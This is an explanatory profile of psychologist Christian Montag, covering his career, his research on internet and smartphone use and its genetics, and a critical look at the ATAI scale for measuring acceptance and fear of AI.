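# Christian Montag: career and research on attitudes toward AI

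## Who is Christian Montag, and what has his career been?

Christian Montag is a German psychologist who studies how people differ in how they use and feel about digital technology. Since April 2025 he has been Distinguished Professor of Cognitive and Brain Sciences at the University of Macau. Before that he held the chair of molecular psychology at Ulm University in Germany. Molecular psychology is the study of how genes and brain chemistry relate to differences in personality and behaviour.

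Montag's work on artificial intelligence (AI) matters to other researchers mainly because of the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale, a questionnaire he developed with colleagues that is short enough to fit into almost any survey. People rate five statements from 0 to 10, which gives one score for acceptance of AI and another for fear of it. Montag came to the subject after years of work on the biology of personality and on excessive internet use. As in personality research, he tends to ask which people welcome AI and which fear it, rather than what the public as a whole thinks.

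Montag has published more than 460 peer-reviewed articles, according to a University of Macau profile from May 2026. In October 2025, the University of Macau (2025) reported that his h-index was 89, meaning that 89 of his papers had at least 89 citations each. It also reported that he ranked 15,078th on Stanford University's citation-based list of the world's top 2 per cent of scientists. These figures cover his whole career, so they are a poor guide to the standing of his AI research, which is a recent part of it. The selected publications in his University of Macau CV give a rough idea of the timing. Three of the six papers from 2024 have AI in their titles or are plainly about it, compared with none of the twelve from 2021 to 2023, although the selection leaves out the ATAI scale itself.

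### From banking to psychology

Montag trained as a bank clerk but left banking for music after two years. To support himself, he learned web development and founded a small company. His band, The Wildflowers, opened for well-known groups and won a record contract, according to *Der Smartphone-Sucht im Genetiklabor auf der Spur* (2015), a profile in Ulm University's magazine, *uni ulm intern*. He became interested in psychology when he met a psychologist by chance on a concert tour.

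He received his diploma in psychology, equivalent to a master's degree, from the University of Giessen in 2006. He began the degree in October 2001 according to his Ulm University CV, *Prof. Dr. Christian Montag*, but the Macau profile dates his return to university to 2004, which would leave only two years for the whole degree. He first encountered molecular psychology while working as a student research assistant, and in October 2006 he joined Martin Reuter's department of personality and biological psychology at the University of Bonn, where he stayed for eight years.

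His doctoral thesis, from June 2009, was an experimental and biological test of the revised reinforcement sensitivity theory. The theory, which goes back to the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray, attributes personality differences to how strongly people's brains respond to reward, threat, and conflicts between the two. For instance, someone whose brain responds strongly to threat should be more fearful in daily life. The University of Bonn gave the thesis its 10,000-euro prize for the best doctorate in any discipline that year.

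Reinforcement sensitivity theory is meant to explain personality. To describe it, psychologists mostly use the Big Five, five broad traits on which people range from low to high: openness (to new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). The Big Five don't explain why one person is more neurotic than another. Molecular psychologists look for part of the explanation in the body. In a typical study, they take DNA samples, identify which variant of a gene each participant carries, and check whether carriers of different variants score differently on a personality questionnaire.

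Results in this field are usually reported as correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that show how closely two measures are related. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, 1 means a perfect linear relation in which both measures rise together, and −1 means a perfect linear relation in which one falls as the other rises. Correlations make relationships look stronger than they are, so it helps to square them. The square is the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one measure that goes along with differences in the other. If neuroticism and fear of AI correlated at 0.3, the shared variance would be 0.09, so 9 per cent of the differences in fear would go along with differences in neuroticism.

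Much of the research that Montag has done and drawn on is cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers measure everyone once. Such a study might find that anxious teenagers spend more time on social media, but it cannot show whether anxiety led to the social media use, the use led to the anxiety, or something else caused both.

In December 2011 Montag completed his habilitation at Bonn, a qualification above the doctorate for which a scholar usually submits a second major body of research. It confers the right to teach a subject independently at a university and is the traditional route to a German professorship. By then he had also begun to publish on internet addiction. In the Macau profile, he recalls that many people regarded the topic as "nonsense". In October 2012 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, granted him 290,840 euros for a project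 on the biological basis of internet and computer game addiction.

### Ulm, with posts in Chengdu and Doha

Montag moved to Ulm in September 2014 as a Heisenberg professor. The German Research Foundation's Heisenberg programme prepares researchers who are ready for a professorship to lead their own field. Candidates must first pass the foundation's review and then find a university where they can establish a new research area. The foundation pays for three years and then decides whether to fund another two. If the foundation and the university both evaluate the work positively, the university makes the post a permanent chair. Montag received 339,400 euros for the first funding period and 249,000 euros for the second, and from October 2019 he held the chair as a W3 professor, the highest professorial grade in Germany. According to his Macau CV, the post ended in 2024, but *Christian Montag*,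 a short biography from the University of Hong Kong, gives 2025.

Montag told the magazine uni ulm intern that he had chosen Ulm because it leaned toward the natural sciences and its psychology institute focused on how people deal with technology and health. His plans on arrival included a database for tracing the genetic basis of depression, studies of the biology of stuttering and of economic decisions, and work on inborn emotional systems such as fear and care. The magazine presented the combination of psychology and molecular genetics as what these plans had in common.

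At Ulm, Montag also stressed the limits of self-report, a problem that returns in his AI research. Most of what psychologists know about people's habits comes from what people say about themselves, usually in questionnaires. Montag thought this was a bad way to measure how much young adults use their phones, because their answers would be very inaccurate and perhaps chosen to make them look good. He preferred to have an app record their use directly, with their consent. Attitudes are harder to record this way. A phone can log how often its owner opens a chatbot, but researchers still mostly have to ask whether the owner fears AI.

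Alongside his post at Ulm, he was an "agreement professor" at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu from April 2016 to February 2022. There he and the neuroscientist Benjamin Becker won a grant of 500,000 yuan, about 65,000 euros, from Sichuan province to look for new treatments for internet addiction by combining drugs, brain imaging and genetics. Since October 2023 he has also been adjunct professor at the College of Science and Engineering of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, Qatar. At Ulm, he was vice-director of the Institute of Psychology and Education from October 2017 and its director from April 2022 to September 2023.

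Montag has also written books for general readers. His profile at the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) lists four in German, including *Homo Digitalis* and *Das Digital-Dilemma*, the latter written with Rüdiger Maas and Klaus Zierer.

### The move to Macau

Montag gave up a tenured chair when he left Ulm. He says Europe's economic climate had changed and research money had become tighter, which made him reconsider his long-term plans. Members of the Macau faculty encouraged him to come. He also cites the city's international character, the university's work across disciplines, and its equipment, especially its own magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. He points out that many universities have no scanner or have to share one with a hospital. These reasons appear in a profile by his new employer, which had reason to emphasize the attractions, but the complaint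 about European funding is also Montag's own.

Besides his professorship, he is an associate director of the university's Institute of Collaborative Innovation, which houses centres for brain science, data science, AI and robotics, and entrepreneurship. According to the University of Macau's staff list, he is one of two associate directors under an interim director, Cheng-Zhong Xu. The other, Zhen Yuan, heads the Centre for Cognitive and Brain Sciences, where Montag's team does its research.

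The largest project described in the May 2026 profile is a database on the thinking and brain health of Macau's residents. Over two to three years, Montag's team plans to collect brain images from 300 to 400 people and combine them with digital phenotyping, which infers traits, habits or health from data recorded by phones and other devices. The team wants to use both to assess mental abilities, particularly those of older adults. In a sample this size, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.1 in either direction, so the database should be able to detect moderate links between phone behaviour and the brain, but weak ones will be hard to distinguish from chance.

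A second project applies the same idea to dementia. The progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia is gradual, and doctors often miss its beginning. Montag's team has started developing a smartphone app that follows people over a long period and records how they type, including their speed and how often they make errors. If their typing gets worse and stays worse, that might be an early sign of decline, long before they would think of seeing a doctor. The approach is appealing because it measures people continuously, in ordinary life, without asking them anything. But a new phone, a stiff finger or a bad night also slows typing, and Montag accepts that these signals still need validation before anyone can use them to detect cognitive ageing.

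His team is also combining behavioural experiments with brain scans to study how patterns of technology use relate to changes in the brain. This work is relevant to his warning that relying too heavily on AI tools may weaken people's own thinking.

### Advice to governments and ties to industry

Montag's advisory work has mostly concerned children and social media. On 15 May 2024 he was one of the experts at a public discussion on the dangers of social media and games for the young, held by the family committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament (*Tagesordnung 67. Sitzung*, 2024). According to *Social media pose considerable risks of psychological harm*, a press release from Ulm University (Weber-Tuckermann, 2024), he had been presenting a consensus paper written with colleagues from six European countries and the United States. It advised against personal social media accounts before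 the age of 13 and in favour of keeping smartphones out of the entire school day. The advice was firmer than the evidence on causes because much of the research was cross-sectional, as Weber-Tuckermann acknowledged. Montag responded that the matter was urgent and that more research should follow. He and Becker proposed in *Nature* that the European Union pay for this research with fines imposed under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

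In the same year he served the European Commission as an expert in connection with that act. From May 2020 to August 2024, he also sat on a medical and psychological advisory board for the body responsible for school quality and teacher training in Baden-Württemberg, the German state that includes Ulm.

AI became the focus of this work in March 2025, when he spoke at a Vatican meeting on the risks and opportunities of AI for children. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences organised the meeting, held from 20 to 22 March, with the World Childhood Foundation and an institute of the Pontifical Gregorian University, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2025). The University of Macau reports that Montag and Queen Silvia of Sweden were among the participants who discussed how to protect children and adolescents online.

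Montag has also had dealings with technology companies, which he lists in his CVs. From October 2018 to September 2022 he belonged to a discussion group on digitalisation and responsibility that Facebook had set up in Germany with the theologian Peter Dabrock, then chairman of the German Ethics Council. According to Meta's *Discussion Round on Digitalism and Responsibility*, the group was meant to discuss the ethical questions that digital technology raises. The first round included five people from Facebook and scholars of law, sociology, philosophy, political science and computing. The scholars included the political scientist Simon Hegelich. In 2021 he, Montag and four others published an article on corporate responsibility in the study of social media use and well-being.

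The other ties are to companies in California. Mindstrong, in Palo Alto, gave him 100,000 euros between October 2018 and January 2020 to study Alzheimer genetics and everyday behaviour, a subject close to that of the app he is now developing in Macau. This was less than 4 per cent of his career research funding, which came largely from public funders and totals more than 2.5 million euros, according to his Macau CV. He has been on the scientific advisory board of Applied Cognition, in Redwood City, since December 2021.

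## What did he find about genes, the internet and smartphones?

Montag became known for research on excessive internet and smartphone use. He first looked for genetic causes, then began using an app to record how people use their phones. The best-known genetic finding has not been confirmed. Recording phone use has since grown into a research field.

### The CHRNA4 study

Internet addiction, now called internet use disorder, is a loss of control over internet use that harms daily life. At Bonn, Montag and his colleagues suspected that it shared biological roots with nicotine dependence. They tested this with a candidate-gene study, which examines only genes chosen in advance on theoretical grounds. They chose CHRNA4, which codes for part of a receptor in the brain. Nicotine and acetylcholine, one of the body's own chemical messengers, both bind to this receptor and help activate the brain's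 reward system.

In *The role of the CHRNA4 gene in internet addiction* (2012), Montag, Kirsch and colleagues asked 843 people about their internet habits and classed 132 of them as problematic users, who thought about the internet all day and felt much worse when they had to go without it. The team compared them with 132 controls of the same age and sex. Everyone has two copies of the CHRNA4 gene, and at the position the team examined, rs1044396, each copy carries either a C or a T. Significantly more problematic users than controls had two Cs. The women in the sample accounted for the difference.

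Montag presented the result confidently, saying in a University of Bonn press release that internet addiction was "not a figment of our imagination" and that there were "clear indications for genetic causes". He also regarded the variant as a biological marker of the condition. But he called for larger studies and acknowledged that the result for women was odd, since many surveys had found men more prone to internet addiction. He suggested that the variant might matter only for some kinds of use, such as social networking.

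Two later studies of the same variant in South Korea had opposite results. *The association between the nicotinic acetylcholine receptor α4 subunit gene (CHRNA4) rs1044396* (Jeong, Rhee and colleagues, 2017) compared 30 men who had gaming disorder with 30 who did not. T made up 8 per cent of the patients' gene copies and 30 per cent of the controls', which fits the German result. But the team had tested 618 variants in 72 genes. The p-value before correction was 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a thousand tests, or about twice in 618. The result survived the correction that Jeong and colleagues chose, but it would have failed a stricter one.

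Park, Sung and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic association of human Corticotropin-Releasing Hormone Receptor 1 (CRHR1) with Internet gaming*, found no link in 230 boys. Two Cs occurred in 59 per cent of the boys with gaming addiction and 62 per cent of the others. Neither study tests the German finding well, because all the participants were male and the German effect came from women. Still, if about three in five people carry the variant whether or not they have a problem, a doctor can't learn much from it about any of them.

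Many findings from candidate-gene studies have failed to replicate. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* attributes this to small samples, selective reporting of positive results and unnoticed differences in ancestry between the groups. Even for depression, which researchers had studied for a long time, Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most popular candidate genes and found little evidence for any of them, as *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders and metabolic phenotypes* recounts. Depression and similar traits depend on a great many variants, each with a tiny effect. A study of a few hundred people will usually miss such effects and will probably overestimate any it does find.

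Montag came to accept much of this criticism. In *Molecular genetics in psychology and personality neuroscience* (2020), he, Richard Ebstein, Philippe Jawinski and Sebastian Markett wrote that the candidate-gene approach had "often (but not always)" failed to produce replicable results. They considered genome-wide scans more fruitful. These scans test variants across the whole genome, usually in very large samples, without choosing a gene in advance. But the scans find statistical associations without explaining them, and the four argued that theory-led studies of particular genes could still help explain them, provided that researchers guarded against false positives.

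Later research has not confirmed the 2012 marker. In *Genetic Polymorphisms and Endocrine Pathways Associated with Problematic Digital-Media Use and Gaming Disorder*, Boumpalou, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) still list CHRNA4 among the genes that may contribute to problematic use, but they judge the evidence too weak to use any single variant as a clinical marker. Genes probably do matter, though researchers don't know which ones are responsible. Jeong and colleagues cite two twin studies that attributed between 48 and 66 per cent of the differences in problematic internet use to genetic influence.

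### Menthal and the recording of phone use

At Bonn, Montag also began working with Alexander Markowetz, a junior professor of computer science. In 2014, they and others argued that psychologists should borrow methods from computer science and record behaviour directly. They called this approach psychoinformatics, a term Tal Yarkoni had introduced in 2012. Their main tool was Menthal, a free Android app that logged when people unlocked their phones, which apps they used and for how long, and sent the data to a server in Bonn. In return, users could see their own totals, and Markowetz compared the app to the scales a dieter needs.

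Menthal came out in early 2014. Dillon (2014) reported in *Smartphone addiction* that a news bulletin promoted it during Germany's most popular reality show, and that up to 100,000 people downloaded it within days, overloading the servers. Murmuras, a company that grew out of the project, says more than 700,000 people eventually took part.

Before the launch, the team had run a six-week pilot with 50 Bonn students. The students activated their phones about 80 times a day, or once every 12 minutes of a 16-hour day. A quarter of them spent at least two hours a day on their phones. WhatsApp took up 15 per cent of phone time, games 13 per cent and Facebook 9 per cent. Montag was surprised by how little time went on calls and text messages. He advised people worried about their use to wear a watch, so they would not pick up the phone to check the time. He told Dillon that this would cut their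 phone use in half, but nothing in the pilot results supports a figure like that.

*Smartphone usage in the 21st century* (2015) was a later and much larger study of 2,418 Menthal users, whose average age was 25. Over four weeks, they spent an average of 162 minutes a day on their phones, including 32 minutes on WhatsApp and 15 on Facebook. Women used WhatsApp for 40 minutes a day and men for 27, and younger people used it more than older people.

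The links with personality were weak. Extraverts spent longer on WhatsApp, but the correlation was 0.18, a shared variance of about 3 per cent. Conscientious people spent less time on it, with a correlation of −0.13 and a shared variance of less than 2 per cent. The app measured each of the Big Five with just two questions, which probably made the links look weaker than they are. The sample was also far from representative, since people had heard about Menthal in the media and chosen to install it. Users could also see their own figures, which may have changed how they behaved.

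Montag argued that phone use should be recorded because people can't accurately report their own. Montag, Błaszkiewicz and colleagues (2015) tested this claim in *Recorded Behavior as a Valuable Resource for Diagnostics in Mobile Phone Addiction* with 58 participants recruited from psychology and computer science classes. The participants estimated their phone use in a normal week, and then a version of Menthal that showed them no feedback recorded their use for five weeks.

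| Average per week | Estimated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of phone use | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Outgoing calls | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| Incoming calls | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Incoming text messages | 9.3 | 24.1 |

People greatly underestimated their calls and incoming texts. Their average estimate of total time was more than five hours too high, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and a few very high guesses seem to have caused most of it. The median estimate was 10.0 hours, and the recorded median was 9.5. Individuals could still have been far off in either direction.

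The study also only partly supported the idea that recordings are better for detecting problems. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about problematic phone use correlated about as well with the hours they had guessed (0.41) as with the hours the app recorded (0.37). For outgoing texts, the scores correlated more strongly with the recordings (0.42) than with the participants' own estimates (0.04). Montag and colleagues recommended combining the two kinds of data, because a log of someone's phone use can't show how that person feels.

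The recorded average is about 87 minutes a day, little more than half the 162 minutes in the WhatsApp study. This may be because people who install an app to monitor their phone habits tend to be heavy users. If so, the higher figure is a poor guide to the average German's phone use.

### From phone logs to digital phenotyping

Digital phenotyping extends the method from recording what people do to inferring what they are like. Extraversion is the best-tested trait. Researchers record how often volunteers call, whom they text, which apps they open and other phone data, and give them a personality questionnaire. They then train a statistical model to predict the questionnaire scores from the phone data. If the model works, its predicted extraversion scores will correlate with the questionnaire scores, and people who make many calls, for example, will tend to get higher predictions.

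Marengo, Elhai and Montag (2023), in *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data*, combined the results of 21 such studies. The average correlation was 0.35 for extraversion (about 12 per cent of variance shared) and between 0.23 and 0.25 for the other four traits (around 6 per cent). Logs of calls and texts were especially useful for predicting extraversion. Models that combined several kinds of data did better than single measures for every trait except neuroticism.

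Even these modest figures may be too high. Marengo and colleagues took the best-performing model from each study, or the strongest single correlation if there was no model. They also ignored whether correlations were positive or negative, so chance results in opposite directions could not cancel out. They included only published studies, which are more likely to report successes.

By 2026, researchers had good evidence that phone data contain some information about personality, but not enough to judge an individual with confidence. Weak predictions can still be valuable to an advertiser or political campaign that targets millions of people, and Marengo and colleagues warn about this kind of misuse. The method is also circular, because the models learn to predict answers to questionnaires, which Montag wanted to get away from. One way around this is to predict something other than personality.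 *Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* used phone data from 752 Germans to predict 42 life outcomes, and the phone-based models outperformed Big Five questionnaires for at least some of them.

Health is harder to infer from phone data. According to uni ulm intern, Montag was already examining in 2015 whether people with depression contact others less and stay at home more during a depressive phase, which their phones could reveal. He hoped that therapists could use such signals to step in early. Models based on these signals have since reached moderate accuracy in studies of depression, but researchers have rarely tested them on new groups of patients, and data are often missing. Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues (2026) observed in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* that most work on mental well-being still examined one phone measure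 at a time, although well-being probably shows in combinations of habits. Montag's planned dementia app in Macau also needs validation.

### Is it an addiction?

Montag remembers when many people dismissed internet addiction as nonsense, but his own use of the word "addiction" has varied. In 2012 he was sure that internet addiction existed. In 2014, when the Menthal app appeared, he told Metro in *Menthal the app that measures addiction to smartphones* that he and his colleagues were "not sure if we can diagnose an addiction yet". In the 2015 study of recorded use, his team acknowledged that "problematic use" might be the better term but kept "addiction", partly for convenience.

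The World Health Organization (WHO) settled part of the dispute by including gaming disorder in the ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. Montag describes the diagnosis as a "3+1" rule in *Von der Gaming Disorder bis zur digitalen Schuluniform* (2025), an article for the German youth-protection magazine *BzKJ Aktuell*. Players must have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other important activities, and carried on despite the problems it causes, normally for 12 months. The "+1" is serious impairment in their lives, such as having to repeat a school year or wrecking a relationship. American psychiatrists have been more cautious, and their manual, the DSM-5, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study.

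Critics object that researchers are turning ordinary behaviour into an illness and stigmatising people who simply play a lot. Montag takes the objection seriously, and he thinks the WHO's requirement of impairment partly addresses it. In a survey of more than 120,000 players he conducted with Halley Pontes and others, about 2 per cent met all the criteria. They played around 40 hours a week, while those with no symptoms played just under 20. Montag points out that long hours alone don't make an addict, since many e-sports players train long hours without losing control. However, the survey relied on self-report, and it is hard to tell whether gaming caused a player's impairment. A depressed teenager may play all night and fail at school without the gaming having caused the failure.

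Montag rejects the term "smartphone addiction" because, as he puts it, an alcoholic isn't addicted to the bottle. The phone gives people constant access to games and social media, which may make bad habits worse, but he thinks the content is the problem. Some evidence for this comes from *Exploring the Associations Between Self-reported Tendencies Toward Smartphone Use Disorder* (2021), in which his group recorded 124 adults' phone use for a week. The number of times they opened Instagram and Snapchat correlated at 0.40 with their scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire. The correlation for Facebook was 0.14, which could be due to chance. The group used the term "smartphone use disorder" in the paper but stressed that it was not an official diagnosis and warned against pathologising everyday life.

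Montag considers it an open question whether heavy social media use can be an addiction. Heavy users often describe symptoms like those of addiction, but he also wants evidence from the brain. In people with a drug addiction, seeing the drug or something associated with it triggers a strong response in the brain's reward system, which they struggle to control. Few brain-imaging studies have looked for this response in heavy users of social media, and hardly any have followed people over time. He adds that clinics for media addiction still mainly see patients with gaming disorder.

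Diagnosis has become more rigorous since the CHRNA4 study, which identified problematic users by questionnaire. In a study published in May 2026, teams from nine places, including Macau, used structured clinical interviews to classify 1,015 people as non-problematic, risky or pathological internet users, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *When online content exerts irresistible pull* (2026).

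Montag doesn't think governments should wait for the dispute to end before regulating social media. Cyberbullying, dangerous online challenges and unrealistic body ideals can harm young people whether or not they are addicted. In his 2025 article he proposed identity checks to enforce the minimum age of 13 that his consensus paper had recommended. He conceded that neither that limit nor Australia's limit of 16 has a firm scientific basis.

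## How did he come to measure attitudes toward AI, and how good is the questionnaire?

The questionnaire grew out of a debate in the German media about whether people would lose their jobs to AI, or whether it would even harm humankind. Some Germans were alarmed, while others were happily using Siri and Alexa. Montag's group at Ulm wanted a quick way to measure such differences. It could ask the volunteers in its Gene Brain Behavior Project, who also answered questionnaires for other studies. A sister project was running in Chengdu, where Montag's collaborator was Benjamin Becker.

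Sindermann, Sha and colleagues (2021) introduced the scale in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*. Cornelia Sindermann, who worked in Montag's department, was the first of the ten authors, and other researchers cite the scale under her name. Montag was listed last, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher.

The team wrote five statements in German, drawing on the debate about AI. Opponents of AI often brought up job losses, and supporters argued that it would help people live and work more effectively. Bilingual researchers translated the statements into Chinese and English and then back into German, so the team could check whether the meaning had changed. Developers of questionnaires normally write far more statements than they need and keep the ones that work best. Sindermann and her colleagues lacked the money to do this in three languages, which they listed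 as a limitation.

### Five statements, two scores

People rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). The Acceptance score is the average rating of the two positive statements, and the Fear score is the average rating of the three negative ones. The last column shows an imaginary participant's answers.

| Item | Statement | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I fear artificial intelligence. | Fear | 3 |
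| 2 | I trust artificial intelligence. | Acceptance | 6 |
| 3 | Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind. | Fear | 1 |
| 4 | Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind. | Acceptance | 8 |
| 5 | Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses. | Fear | 7 |

This person's Acceptance score is (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, and their Fear score is (3 + 1 + 7) / 3 = 3.7. Without the statement about jobs, their Fear score would be 2. People can expect AI to eliminate many jobs without being afraid of it, and the jobs statement has been the weakest of the five in several samples.

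### The first tests

The first participants were 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK. They answered online, and more than four in five were university students.

| | Germany | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Acceptance | 4.81 | 6.88 | 5.22 |
| Average Fear | 4.64 | 4.24 | 5.15 |
| Reliability of Acceptance | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Reliability of Fear | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
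| Misfit of the two-score model (RMSEA) | 0.075 | 0.202 | 0.127 |
| Loading of the job-loss statement | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The reliability figures are values of Cronbach's alpha, which is closer to 1 when people answer the statements that make up a score more consistently. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, and five of the six values are lower. At 0.65, roughly a third of the variation in people's scores is noise. For a German participant with an Acceptance score of 7, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.2 points either way, so the person could be lukewarm or very positive about AI. The scale is therefore unsuitable for judging individuals, but it works better for groups because averaging cancels out much of the noise.

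To test whether the scores were related to willingness to use AI products, the team asked the German and Chinese participants how willing they were to use self-driving cars, Siri, Alexa and two humanoid robots, Pepper and Erica. Acceptance correlated with willingness at between 0.31 and 0.47, depending on the product and country, a shared variance of 10 to 22 per cent. The correlations for fear were weaker, from −0.10 to −0.25, so people who feared AI were only slightly less willing to use these products. The team had also asked how much people trusted each product, but left those ratings out of the analysis because the scale already contains the statement "I trust artificial intelligence", and the repeated word could have inflated the correlations.

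The scale came after a short introduction to AI and the questions about products, and these might have influenced the answers. Sindermann and colleagues therefore surveyed another 82 people in Chengdu without the introduction. The averages were similar, at 6.93 for Acceptance and 3.99 for Fear. But 82 people are too few to rule out a modest influence, and the reliability of Acceptance in this group was only 0.51.

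The two-score model fit worst in the main Chinese sample. The team tested it with confirmatory factor analysis, which starts by assuming that one underlying attitude drives the answers to items 2 and 4, and another drives those to items 1, 3 and 5. The researchers calculate how closely the five answers should correlate if this is true, then compare the result with the actual correlations. The RMSEA measures the mismatch. Zero is a perfect fit, and researchers usually accept values below 0.08. The value was below this limit in Germany, above it in the UK, and far above it in China. The RMSEA can exaggerate the misfit of models as small as this one, but most of the other measures of fit were poor in China too.

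Sindermann and her colleagues thought the job-loss statement was the likely cause. A statement's loading shows how strongly it is tied to the underlying attitude, and squaring the loading gives the share of the differences in people's answers that goes along with that attitude. In China, the job-loss statement had a loading of 0.23, which gives a share of only about 5 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent for "I fear artificial intelligence". The team suggested that students at a technical university expected to work with AI and so did not see it as a threat to their jobs. They thought the statement might work better among people who already had jobs. They kept it, but advised later researchers to decide for each sample whether to include it.

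### The gap between Germany and China

The Chinese participants scored two points higher on Acceptance than the Germans, but this doesn't establish that they accept AI more, although the Chinese government's heavy investment in AI would be a plausible reason. Comparing averages requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. The loadings were similar enough across the three countries to compare correlations. However, the scale failed the stricter requirement for comparing averages, which is that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers wherever they live. A German and a Chinese student who accept AI equally might still choose different numbers, perhaps because a translated word is stronger than the original or because people in one country avoid low ratings.

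Three-quarters of the German participants were women and about two-thirds of the Chinese participants were men, and men tended to accept AI more. Gender can't explain the gap, though, since Chinese women averaged 6.67 and German men 5.75. The choice of university is a more serious problem, because 284 of the Chinese participants came from the project at the technical university in Chengdu.

A second study makes that explanation less likely. In *Acceptance and Fear of Artificial Intelligence*, Sindermann, Yang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 367 people in Germany and 879 in China. The Chinese participants were mainly students on psychology courses at Tianjin Normal University and their friends. They still scored far higher on Acceptance, averaging 6.50 against 4.26 in Germany. The difference in Fear disappeared, with both countries averaging 4.09. Recruitment therefore doesn't seem to fully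 explain the higher Chinese acceptance, although a difference in how people use the scale could still account for some of it.

### Personality explains little

The main purpose of the 2022 study was to find out what sort of person accepts or fears AI. Sindermann analysed the data and wrote the first draft, and she and Montag contributed equally to the paper. Participants completed the ATAI scale and a Big Five questionnaire. The team expected neurotic people to fear AI more and accept it less.

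People who scored higher on neuroticism were slightly more afraid of AI. Neuroticism correlated with Fear at 0.14 in both Germany and China, a shared variance of 2 per cent. The team had tested ten correlations in each country, and when it corrected for this, the German one was no longer significant. The Chinese one was still significant after the correction, but narrowly missed significance once the team took age, gender and other traits into account. Unreliable scores weaken observed correlations, but adjusting for this would raise the two figures only to about 0.18 and 0.22, or 3 to 5 per cent of the variance.

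The other links appeared only in China, where open and agreeable people were more accepting of AI (correlations of 0.19 and 0.17) and agreeable people were also less afraid of it (−0.15). In Germany, none of these correlations differed clearly from zero. Montag then turned to the inborn emotional systems that had interested him since he arrived in Ulm. In *Affective neuroscience theory and attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2024), he, Raian Ali and Kenneth Davis found that people more prone to sadness tended to fear AI more.

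These studies all used the same five statements, so a quirk of the scale could be mistaken for an effect of personality. Montag, Schulz and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Revisiting associations between personality and attitudes towards AI by considering different AI-attitude-frameworks*, which measured attitudes in more than one way. It also compared Germany with Singapore instead of China.

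An outside study, *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024), used a different questionnaire with 298 Americans. Agreeable people had more positive attitudes, as in China, while neuroticism made no clear difference. People inclined to believe conspiracy theories were more negative about AI. Age, gender and all the personality measures together explained 14 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

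### One attitude or two?

Stein and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire because they were dissatisfied with the existing ones, including the ATAI. They argue that acceptance and fear are opposite ends of a single dimension, from aversion to enthusiasm, and that scoring them separately only makes the results harder to interpret. They attribute the labels "acceptance" and "fear" to another questionnaire, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), but the objection applies to the ATAI too. They also criticise the ATAI's low reliability.

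Their alternative, the ATTARI-12, has six positive and six negative statements and produces one score. Its reliability was 0.93 among 490 Americans. Much of this advantage over the ATAI comes from its length rather than from better statements. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable a score would be with more statements of the same quality. If the ATAI's two Acceptance statements, which have a reliability of 0.65, became twelve, the reliability would be (6 × 0.65) / (1 + 5 × 0.65) = 0.92, almost the same as the ATTARI-12's.

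The evidence that people have only one attitude toward AI is mixed. When Stein and colleagues assumed a single attitude behind all twelve answers, their model fitted poorly, but it fitted well once they added a separate factor for the negative statements. The general attitude then accounted for 79 per cent of the variance the statements shared, and the extra factor for the other 21 per cent. They attribute the 21 per cent to wording, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read. But it could also reflect real fear that is partly independent of enthusiasm. This analysis can't separate the two explanations, because the negatively worded statements are also the ones that express dislike or worry.

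Montag thinks it is worth distinguishing positive from negative attitudes toward AI. In an essay for the University of Macau's magazine, he describes a study of Chinese participants in which people with positive attitudes did not necessarily have fewer negative ones. Some were both enthusiastic and anxious about AI. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) also consider this ambivalence something a general scale should capture.

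Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test when they developed the *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* with 604 American adults. They began with 96 statements, reversed the scoring of the negative ones, and tried to build a single scale by repeatedly removing the statements that fitted worst. After they had removed 82, only positive statements were left, so they built two scales instead, one positive and one negative, with eight statements each. Scores on the two scales correlated at only −0.29, a shared variance of 8 per cent. Better-educated participants were more positive about AI but no less negative, which is hard to explain if the two attitudes are opposites.

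A tendency to agree could still explain part of this result, because someone who agrees with everything scores high on both scales, which makes the scores look less opposed than they are. Participants with more anxiety, depression and stress scored slightly higher on both. Krägeloh and colleagues suggest that distress makes people more alert to both the benefits and the dangers of AI, but a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern.

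Montag's German data are closer to the critics' view than his essay is. Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items*, gave the ATAI and the GAAIS to two German-speaking samples of 151 and 386 people. They also asked one question about positive attitudes toward AI and one about negative attitudes. In the larger sample, Acceptance and Fear correlated at about −0.6. Answers to the two single questions correlated at about −0.75, which means they shared more than half their variance.

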